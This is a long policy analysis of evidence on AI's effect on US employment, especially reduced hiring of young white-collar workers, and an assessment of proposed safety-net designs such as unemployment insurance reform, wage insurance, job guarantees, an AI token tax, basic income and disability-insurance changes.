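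Slow adoption gives workers time, but it also makes current employment data a poor guide to what will happen once firms reorganise around AI. The change may come suddenly, since AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of recessions. A firm may keep its clerks for years after software could replace them, then dismiss them all when sales fall. EIG accepts that comparisons with the China shock would be useless if AI upended the job market overnight.

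### Fewer people hired

The newest estimate of missing office jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that works on training and job transitions. They calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept to its 2005–19 path (about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million), as Irwin and Brown report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs. They name AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

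White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The estimate of missing jobs also includes 800,000 that would exist only if the old trend had continued, so it depends on which years set the trend. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, earlier used growth from 2015 to 2019 and found a shortfall of about three million (Levanon, *Three Million Missing Jobs*). Those were boom years, while the longer period used for the newer estimate includes the 2008–09 recession. The two estimates also do not seem to cover exactly the same industries.

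RAISE US has its own interest in the subject. It began with more than $500 million to spend on education and training, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. This is a reason to be careful about the explanation, but not to dismiss the figure, which comes from simple arithmetic.

The timing of the decline suggests that AI didn't cause all of it. Employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had fallen 1.9 percent by early 2026 even though output grew, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). The chatbots of 2022 could replace few workers. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates sharply that March, and SIEPR cites two papers finding that hiring in AI-exposed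 occupations started to fall after rates began rising but before ChatGPT's release.

The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses data on millions of workers from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been had it kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. For example, if employment in less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, employment in exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 89. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

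Most of the gap came from reduced hiring. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace their own work, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with a task. The gap remained after the researchers excluded technology firms and allowed for interest rates and remote work. They also report evidence against an AI explanation: the gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the differences began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. They describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused. The 2025 version put the decline at 16 percent, but it was calculated differently, to allow for problems at individual firms, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how fast the gap is growing.

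In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Fed study, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. They estimate a slight effect on national unemployment. American factory employment fell in a similar way during the China shock, when much of the decline came from young people who never got factory jobs. Of the older findings, this one seems to be carrying over most clearly.

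### Studies that find little effect

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026, where harm from AI seemed most likely. It uses a national household survey to track people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Because unemployment in this group always rises in summer, the study compares June, July and August with the same months in earlier years. It finds no spike in unemployment, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees.

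The official unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has not recently looked for work, so Fairlie and Wu added graduates who said they wanted a job but were not searching. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the adjusted rate still showed no significant increase in 2026. The result is good evidence against a sudden collapse but weaker evidence against a modest effect, because a survey of the whole population includes few recent graduates.

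Other studies reached similar conclusions. Since 2022, unemployment has risen 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR. Only 5 percent of firms in the Census survey reported any effect of AI on employment, and as many reported gains as losses. A large Danish study found that AI had changed how people spent their time at work but not their employment, hours or earnings. SIEPR also cites a study in which employment grew 10 percent over two years at firms that adopted AI, though growing firms may be more likely to buy new software.

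California's unemployment records show a similar pattern statewide. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues found no surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. These occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–19. But claims rose among college graduates in highly exposed occupations, and rose sharply among highly exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technology companies were also reversing their pandemic hiring in those years, so AI may explain only part of these increases. The Bay Area result is still a reason to be cautious about EIG's figure of 1.2, because job losses can be much more concentrated than exposure scores.

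These results can be reconciled. If a graduate who would have become a junior programmer takes a job in a shop instead, programming employment falls but unemployment does not rise. She also doesn't appear in unemployment claims, because nobody laid her off. There is fairly good evidence that employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but it is still unclear how much of the decline AI has caused. None of the studies shows mass displacement of experienced workers.

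AI may also affect pay before it affects employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) used records of Claude use and found no change in employment in highly exposed occupations, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023. The decline was 10.7 percent among the lowest-paid quarter of workers, with no significant effect among top earners. The wage finding, by two employees of the asset manager Apollo, conflicts with the ADP data, in which base pay hardly responded. If the wage finding is right, AI also resembles the China shock in that low-paid workers lose most.

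Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) finds no consensus about AI's effect on jobs so far, but it reports surveys in which 55 percent of business leaders and 68 percent of investors expected less entry-level hiring.

### Which benefits a person without a first job can claim

A worker needs both past earnings and a layoff to claim unemployment insurance. Someone who finishes college and applies for jobs for a year has neither, so she gets nothing, even if AI is the reason no one hired her. Longer or more generous unemployment benefits would not help her.

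Disability insurance also requires a work record. Younger applicants need fewer years of work than a 55-year-old, but someone who has never worked cannot meet even the lower requirement. SSI requires no work record, but a healthy graduate would not qualify for it either. She may live with her parents, return to college or take a job she could have got without a degree, none of which would increase benefit claims.

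Experienced office workers can claim unemployment insurance, but it replaces a smaller share of a high salary. California pays half of previous earnings, up to $450 a week. An accountant who earned $90,000 a year would get 26 percent of his old pay, while a machine operator who earned $50,000 would get 47 percent.

If the accountant has a bad back, he will probably find it harder than the operator to get disability benefits. The vocational grid favours older applicants with less education, but many office workers would be turned down before it was applied, because they could still do their old desk jobs. The same applies to a 58-year-old clerk with a high-school diploma. A displaced office worker with severe depression might have a stronger claim, because an examiner would have to judge whether she could still concentrate and deal with other people.

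### How many disability claims AI job losses might produce

The 2013 China study implies about 9.9 new disability recipients for every 100 people by which employment fell. Applying that ratio to AI gives:

extra disability recipients = net jobs lost × 0.099

A net loss of one million jobs would therefore add about 99,000 people to the disability rolls, equal to 1.4 percent of the 7.03 million disabled workers receiving benefits in May 2026. Their benefits would cost about $1.9 billion a year at the average of $1,630 a month, not counting Medicare. They would probably join the rolls over several years, since the China study compared places over periods of seven to ten years.

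This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it applies only to net losses. If AI eliminated a million jobs and 600,000 of the people affected found other work, the figure would be about 40,000. Multiplying the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs by 0.099 would be wrong, because many of the people who might have held those jobs are working elsewhere.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The 3 and 17 percent in the table are the rough limits of the China ratio's margin of error, and the other adjustments are invented to illustrate the calculation.

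| Assumption | Extra recipients per million net jobs lost |
|---|---|
| Same ratio as in the China shock (9.9%) | 99,000 |
| Ratio of 3% | 30,000 |
| Ratio of 17% | 170,000 |
| Half as many of those affected have a work record | 49,500 |
| Desk workers qualify half as often as people in factory towns did | 49,500 |
| Half as many have a work record, and those who do qualify half as often | 25,000 |
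| Losses fall on older manual workers, who qualify 1.5 times as often | 148,500 |

During the China shock, factories also cut back on hiring young people, so the 9.9 percent already reflects some people who never had a job to lose. Adjusting for work records would lower the ratio for AI only if such people made up a larger share of those affected than they did in the China shock.

Other evidence points to a figure below 99,000. The Great Recession added only about one recipient for every 20 extra people unemployed at its peak, and Social Security's appeal judges have become stricter since the years the China study covers. If the figure turns out higher, the most likely reason is that automation has spread to physical work. If software replaced a 57-year-old truck driver with a bad back and a high-school diploma, he would have much the same claim as the machine operator.

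AI would have to destroy nearly eight million jobs to hit its ten most exposed commuting zones as hard as Chinese imports hit theirs. At the China ratio of new disability recipients to lost jobs, that would add about 760,000 recipients. If half as many workers had the necessary work records and their chance of qualifying were also halved, the figure would be about 190,000. Even at the full China ratio, about nine in ten lost jobs would not be matched by a new disability award.

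## Safety-net designs for AI job loss, judged by the evidence

Members of Congress introduced a series of bills in 2026 for workers who might lose jobs to AI, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Think tanks and AI companies have also published plans. Most of these proposals adapt programmes that governments have already run, and the record of those programmes suggests six questions to ask about any design.

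- Does it reach most of the people harmed? Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) missed most of the workers it was meant for.
- Does it pay quickly? In 2009 the average TAA decision came almost four months late.
- Can people claim without proving that AI cost them the job?
- Can they work without losing the support, as recipients of disability insurance often cannot?
- Does it help people whom nobody hired in the first place?
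- Will it last through a change of government? Congress let TAA lapse in 2022, and Brookings also treats political durability as a mark of a good policy.

Proving that AI caused a job loss will probably be harder than proving that trade did. If an insurer leaves 40 posts unfilled as its claims software improves, no plant closes and nobody can identify the 40 people who would have been hired. Some companies may also blame AI for layoffs that result from over-hiring, a practice Brookings calls "AI washing". The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* warns that it would be hard to define who qualifies for a separate AI programme, and that the programme would depend on Congress to renew it. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* says bluntly, "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." Both would rather repair unemployment insurance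 for everyone.

### Repairing unemployment insurance

Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats proposed such a repair in October. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would make every state pay at least 26 weeks of benefits, and it sets a minimum rate:

weekly benefit = 75% of weekly pay in the worker's best recent quarter, or the state maximum if that is lower

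The state maximum would have to be at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. If that average were $1,500, the maximum would be at least $1,000. The machine operator earned $50,000 a year, or $962 a week, so she would get $721 a week. California currently pays at most $450 a week.

A bill from Senator Wyden would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). People displaced by technology could get up to 26 more weeks while retraining, though Blake also cites a Roll Call report that income support during retraining could last up to two years. The bill would also create a jobseeker's allowance for gig workers and others outside the regular system, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage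 Security* (2026). A separate Wyden bill would fund worker assistance by taxing data-centre operators and ending several of their tax breaks.

The 8.5 percent trigger can miss job losses when people stop looking for work, because they no longer count as unemployed. In the places hit by imports during the China shock, nearly three-quarters of the people left without jobs stopped looking. In a group of 100 adults with 62 in the labour force and unemployment at 4.5 percent, the rate would reach 8.5 percent after about 2.5 people lost work if they all kept looking, but only after about 7 did if nearly three-quarters stopped. A sudden national slump would probably leave more people searching, at least at first, but a slow loss of jobs could do a lot of damage without triggering any extra weeks of benefits. A trigger based on the share of adults with jobs would catch more of these losses.

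The bill would let a claimant with a $1,000 weekly benefit earn $333 a week before the state reduced the benefit. If the state then cut the benefit by a dollar for every further dollar she earned, she would have $1,333 a week in total whether she earned $400 or $900, and her benefit would end once she earned $1,000.

Higher benefits do not help people who never apply. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people did not apply in 2022, partly because of confusing rules and complicated forms. Employers also have an incentive to contest claims, because their payroll tax usually rises when former staff collect benefits. The Economic Policy Institute wants to change that incentive.

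States would have until January 2028 to adopt the bill's main benefit standards. The bill's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won the House and Senate (Harris 2026, *The First 10 Things Congress Should Do for Working Families*). But supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, and President Trump could veto it. If it passed, it would probably be harder to abolish than TAA was, because unemployment insurance dates from 1935 and serves workers in every state and industry.

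Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the speed and scale of AI job loss does not excuse failing to pass policies that would help workers now. This is a good argument for repairing unemployment insurance, which would help people laid off for any reason, but a weaker one for a programme useful only if AI destroyed millions of jobs.

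### Letting unions pay the benefits

In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that workers choose between their state's unemployment fund and one run by a union or another certified worker organisation. Employer and worker contributions would go to the chosen fund, with federal subsidies on top. The union fund would pay benefits, help with the job search and arrange retraining. In a poll for CSAIP, which published the proposal, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments on both sides.

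Unions might improve take-up of unemployment benefits. Budd and McCall found in 1997 that unionised blue-collar workers who lost their jobs were about 23 percent more likely to receive them than similar non-union workers. But fewer than 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings found that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionised. The worker funds would have to recruit office staff who have never dealt with a union.

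They would also be an obvious political target. Sweden has long had union-linked unemployment funds. In 2007 a centre-right government sharply raised members' fees, and hundreds of thousands of people left the funds. The unions lost members too. An American version would need protection against a government that wanted weaker unions.

### Insuring the wage

Wage insurance, which got displaced workers over 50 back to work sooner, also appears in several AI plans. In 2001 Robert Litan and Lori Kletzer proposed covering half the difference between a displaced worker's old and new pay, up to $10,000 a year, until two years after the layoff. Workers would not have needed to show that trade caused the layoff. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which Litan published in October 2026, is a costed plan to protect workers from disruption by AI.

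*Resilient by Design* includes wage insurance in a two-tier scheme. If AI raises unemployment only briefly, an "AI Adjustment Insurance" would give displaced workers longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If AI leaves large numbers of people permanently without work, an income guarantee would take over. The scheme doesn't depend on a single forecast, but its first tier would require someone to decide which workers were displaced by AI. Brookings reports that Anthropic has also proposed some form of wage insurance.

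Wage insurance works better when eligibility doesn't depend on the cause of the layoff. An official would need only the worker's old and new wages from payroll records, and could start paying within weeks. The insurance would also have to reach people automatically, since only about half of those eligible under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had heard of it.

### One household under three designs

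Suppose a 52-year-old analyst loses a job that paid $100,000 a year. She searches for 20 weeks and takes a job at 60 percent of her old wage, or $60,000. In her state, the maximum unemployment benefit is $450 a week and the average wage is $1,500 a week. The table shows her household's pre-tax income from each design over the two years after the layoff. The second column assumes that she never finds a job.

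| | New job after 20 weeks | No job for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Pay lost | $103,000 | $200,000 |
| Current unemployment benefits | $9,000 | $11,700 |
| Senate bill, without retraining support | $20,000 | $26,000, or $52,000 with 52 weeks of benefits |
| Wage insurance for half the gap, plus current benefits | $41,300 | $11,700 |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month, plus current benefits | $33,000 | $35,700 |

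Wage insurance is worth the most to her if she finds a job and nothing extra if she doesn't. A limit of $10,000 a year would cut the $41,300 to about $25,200, and her new job would have paid too much to qualify for TAA's version. The table overstates basic income's value as insurance, because she would have received the same $24,000 if she had kept her job, and her taxes would probably have gone up to help pay for it.

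None of the three designs would help her much in the years that follow. At 54 she would still earn $40,000 a year less than before, with 13 years until full retirement age.

Health insurance could use up much of this money. Edwards (2026) calls it the main obstacle to helping the long-term unemployed, because people who lose employer coverage can keep it only by paying the employer's share as well as their own. The average family plan cost about $27,000 a year in 2025, according to the health-policy group KFF. At that price, 20 weeks would cost around $10,400, more than the analyst's current unemployment benefits for the same period. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, has called for "portable" benefits that people keep when they change employers or work for themselves, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence*.

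### Public jobs and a tax on tokens

A job guarantee offers work instead of a payment. Representative Ayanna Pressley's version would pay at least $25 an hour for locally run jobs, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Her proposal is a resolution, so it sets a goal but creates no programme. Senator Chris Van Hollen's Ready to Work Act would fund temporary jobs for the two million long-term unemployed Americans, according to Brown's *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (2026). Edwards suggests the smaller step of letting people choose public work, for example with AmeriCorps or the Census Bureau, instead of unemployment benefits.

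A full-time job at $25 an hour pays $52,000 a year, so a million of them would cost $52 billion in wages alone. That hourly wage is also more than the machine operator earned in the furniture factory. The median American wage was just under $24 an hour in 2024, so a $25 job guarantee open to everyone would compete with roughly half of existing jobs, and many people might leave private employers to take it. Limiting the guarantee to the long-term unemployed, as Van Hollen does, would avoid most of that competition.

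A public job guarantee looks better as a lasting source of work than as a way back to ordinary work. In 2020 an Austrian town began guaranteeing a job to everyone who had been unemployed for a year or more. Kasy and Lehner found that participants had higher incomes and felt more secure and more valued, though only 62 people took part. Card, Kluve and Weber (2018) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes and found that public-sector jobs did little to help people find ordinary work later.

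Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee would pay for public jobs by taxing AI companies. "We need a mass employment program", Casar wrote in The American Prospect (2026). Their bill would tax either the value of tokens, the units of data that AI models process, or revenue from AI services, whichever raises more, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The rates would start at 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue when unemployment is 5 percent or lower, and rise as unemployment rises. The money would fund jobs in construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

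If a company's tokens were worth $60 billion a year and its taxable revenue were $50 billion, it would owe $1.5 billion at the starting rate of 3%, enough to pay about 29,000 people $52,000 each. Paying a million people that wage would take about $1.7 trillion in taxable revenue at the same rate, many times what the leading AI companies earn today. Higher rates would help in a crisis, but they depend on the unemployment rate, which can leave out many people who have lost work.

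*A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills 2025) would instead use an index of job disruption as the trigger and tax corporate shares when the index rose. Congress could pass such a law now, and companies would pay nothing unless the losses came. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested private insurance that pays out if machines take most jobs. At a 1 percent yearly risk, insuring one year of a $30,000 wage would cost about $300 a year, but the person would need income for much longer if the jobs never came back.

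### Basic income

A basic income passes more of the six tests than any other design. It reaches everyone, requires no proof of what caused a job loss, and continues when people work. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future argues for an unconditional floor instead of "a maze of conditional programs", because people could then look for work, train or move without first falling into crisis.

The main problem with a universal basic income is its cost. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year before any of it came back in tax, close to half of current federal spending. Most of that would go to people who had not lost a job, so a targeted programme with the same budget could pay each displaced worker far more.

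It also lacks support from some people who expect serious disruption. Democracy Journal published a case for "universal economic dignity" instead. Fortune (2026) reports that workers in a Milken-Harris poll supported wage insurance and wanted help getting through the transition, not "a check to sit it out". Giving people a share of AI companies might be more popular. According to Osmonbekov, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. But income from shares rises and falls with profits, so a household could not count on it to pay the rent.

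### The graduate who was never hired

Several designs that would help the analyst would do nothing for a graduate who has never had a job, because she has no previous wage to insure.

| Design | Must AI have caused the loss? | After taking a lower-paid full-time job | For a graduate never hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | Only for retraining support | Usually nothing | Possibly the jobseeker's allowance |
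| General wage insurance | No | Part of the pay gap | Nothing |
| Solidarity Insurance | No | Usually nothing | Nothing without a work record |
| Job guarantee | No | Nothing, but a public job remains an option | A job paying at least $25 an hour |
| Basic income | No | The full amount | The full amount |

The Senate bill also has sections on student workers and on how much past work a claimant needs, so a graduate who worked part-time at college might qualify for regular benefits. But an allowance would still leave her without a first job. A tax credit proposed by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would not help her either, because it pays companies up to $2,500 a year for each employee they train in AI skills.

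Britain's Future Jobs Fund, which began in 2009, came closer to what she needs. It paid for six-month jobs for young people who had been on benefits for a long time. The government's 2012 evaluation found that, two years after starting, participants were more likely to be in unsubsidised work than similar people who had not taken part. It estimated a net gain to society of about £7,750 per participant. Few participants resembled an unemployed computer-science graduate, but a subsidised first job might help her for the same reason, by giving employers something besides a degree to judge.

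### Changing disability insurance

Some displaced workers will claim disability insurance whatever else Congress does, so its rules matter too. One option is to replace the earnings limit with a gradual reduction:

monthly benefit = $1,630 − ½ × earnings above $1,690

The machine operator whose raise to $1,700 cost her the whole benefit would lose only $5 of it. If she earned $2,690, she would still get $1,130 in benefits, and the benefit would end only when her earnings reached $4,950.

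Social Security tested such a reduction in the Benefit Offset National Demonstration, a large randomised trial that began in 2011. The trial increased spending on benefits but did not clearly raise average earnings. In Norway, however, Kostøl and Mogstad (2014) found that letting recipients keep more of their benefit raised employment among those under 50, though not among older recipients. A gradual reduction would treat the operator more fairly, but these results give little reason to expect many people her age to return to work. It would also make the programme more attractive to new applicants, whom neither study included.

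Another option is to pay partial benefits from the start. The Netherlands bases payments partly on how much earning capacity a person has lost, and the United States already rates injured veterans on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. A worker with a moderate back problem might get half a benefit and look for lighter work instead of spending years proving that she can't work at all. But some people who now receive a full award would get less, and examiners would have to make even finer judgements.

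Help might work better if it came before a disability claim. In 2010, Autor and Duggan proposed that employers carry private insurance to pay for partial wages, rehabilitation and workplace adjustments for about two years before a worker could move to the federal disability programme. But a factory that has closed cannot offer its workers lighter jobs, so help for displaced workers would have to come from a public agency and follow them to a new employer. In a randomised trial of American disability recipients with serious mental illness, about 60 percent of those offered job support and treatment worked at some point in two years, compared with 40 percent of the others, but few earned enough to leave the rolls.

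Tightening the disability rules during a wave of layoffs would be riskier than any of these reforms. If 20,000 people lost out on benefits because of stricter rules, and they fared like the borderline applicants whom judges refused between 2007 and 2015, about 5,300 would have any earnings four years later. Only about 2,400 would earn more than the programme's limit. Some of the rest would win benefits on a later attempt. A government that wants stricter rules would do less harm by introducing them when employers are hiring and other support is already in place.

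### The objection that safety nets idle workers

Solon and Gramm object that expanded safety nets could "idle millions of workers". They argue that new technology makes a country richer by freeing people and investment for more valuable uses, and they credit American prosperity partly to the country's ability to move them. The faster people and investment move, the larger the gain. By their reasoning, a programme that pays people to wait wastes money and also gives up some of what AI could produce.

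The evidence on work partly supports this. If doubling the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks kept each of a million recipients out of work for 3 to 13 weeks longer, the lost work would equal 58,000 to 250,000 people being out of work for a year. Austria's long unemployment benefits, American disability awards and unconditional cash also reduced work, though cash only slightly.

*Resilient by Design* argues that such effects are generally limited, and that they matter less if AI makes jobs scarce throughout the economy. If ten people want one vacancy and an unemployed accountant waits another month before taking a job, someone else fills the vacancy and the country loses little output.

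The China shock also counts against the objection, because few displaced American workers moved smoothly into better jobs even though they received little help.

Evidence from the Great Recession gives little support to the claim, sometimes made by advocates of temporary help, that people will otherwise end up on disability insurance for life.

Solon and Gramm's argument is strongest against paying years of benefits to people close to retirement while employers are hiring. It is weak against wage insurance, which pays only people who work. Third Way, a centrist think tank, calls skills the most powerful defence against technological disruption, but retraining also keeps people out of work for months.

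### Slowing the layoffs

Governments can also try to slow displacement. Brookings calls such measures "brakes", and states have started to adopt them. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community-college teachers and mental-health professionals. Other state bills would make employers assess the effect on jobs before they automate, and New York legislators have proposed taxing companies that replace workers or denying them subsidies. Molly Kinder, who studied clerical workers at Brookings, wants policies that encourage employers to keep their staff, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*. Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who launched RAISE US, told Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* that she fears mass unemployment would lead to rules that stop AI and to "rioting in the streets". On that view, a good safety net would allow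 a country to do without such measures.

China has gone further in regulating dismissals. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which a company had eliminated an employee's position because of AI and argued that circumstances had changed materially since the contract was signed. The arbitrator rejected this defence because the law reserves it for unforeseeable events such as natural disasters, and the company had chosen to adopt AI. *China on AI Job Loss*, by Stephen G., reports that the company had to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000). The authorities said that employers in this situation should first try to change the contract, retrain the worker or find them another post.

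The ruling may protect fewer people than it seems. Chinese companies can let short-term contracts expire or hire through agencies, and many workers avoid arbitration because they fear it will hurt their chances of finding another job. Liu Qingfeng, head of the AI company iFlytek, has proposed special unemployment insurance for AI job losses and a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. A trade-union official has suggested studying other countries' limits on how many workers a company may replace in one kind of job. A large scheme would be hard to fund. Between 2016 and 2020 the central government committed 100 billion yuan to support 1.3 million displaced coal workers, about 77,000 yuan each, and expected local governments to contribute similar sums. Many of those governments are now deeply in debt.

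Restrictions on dismissal also make employers more careful about hiring. Kugler and Pica (2008) found that when Italy made dismissals more expensive for small firms in 1990, those firms both dismissed and hired fewer people. If AI has so far mainly reduced the hiring of young workers, a ban on AI layoffs would protect the people who are least affected.

More time would still help experienced staff. If a company needs 60 clerks where it used to need 100, and 10 percent leave each year, it can shrink to 60 in about five years without dismissing anyone. But it would hire no new clerks in those five years, which would hurt the graduates who would have applied.
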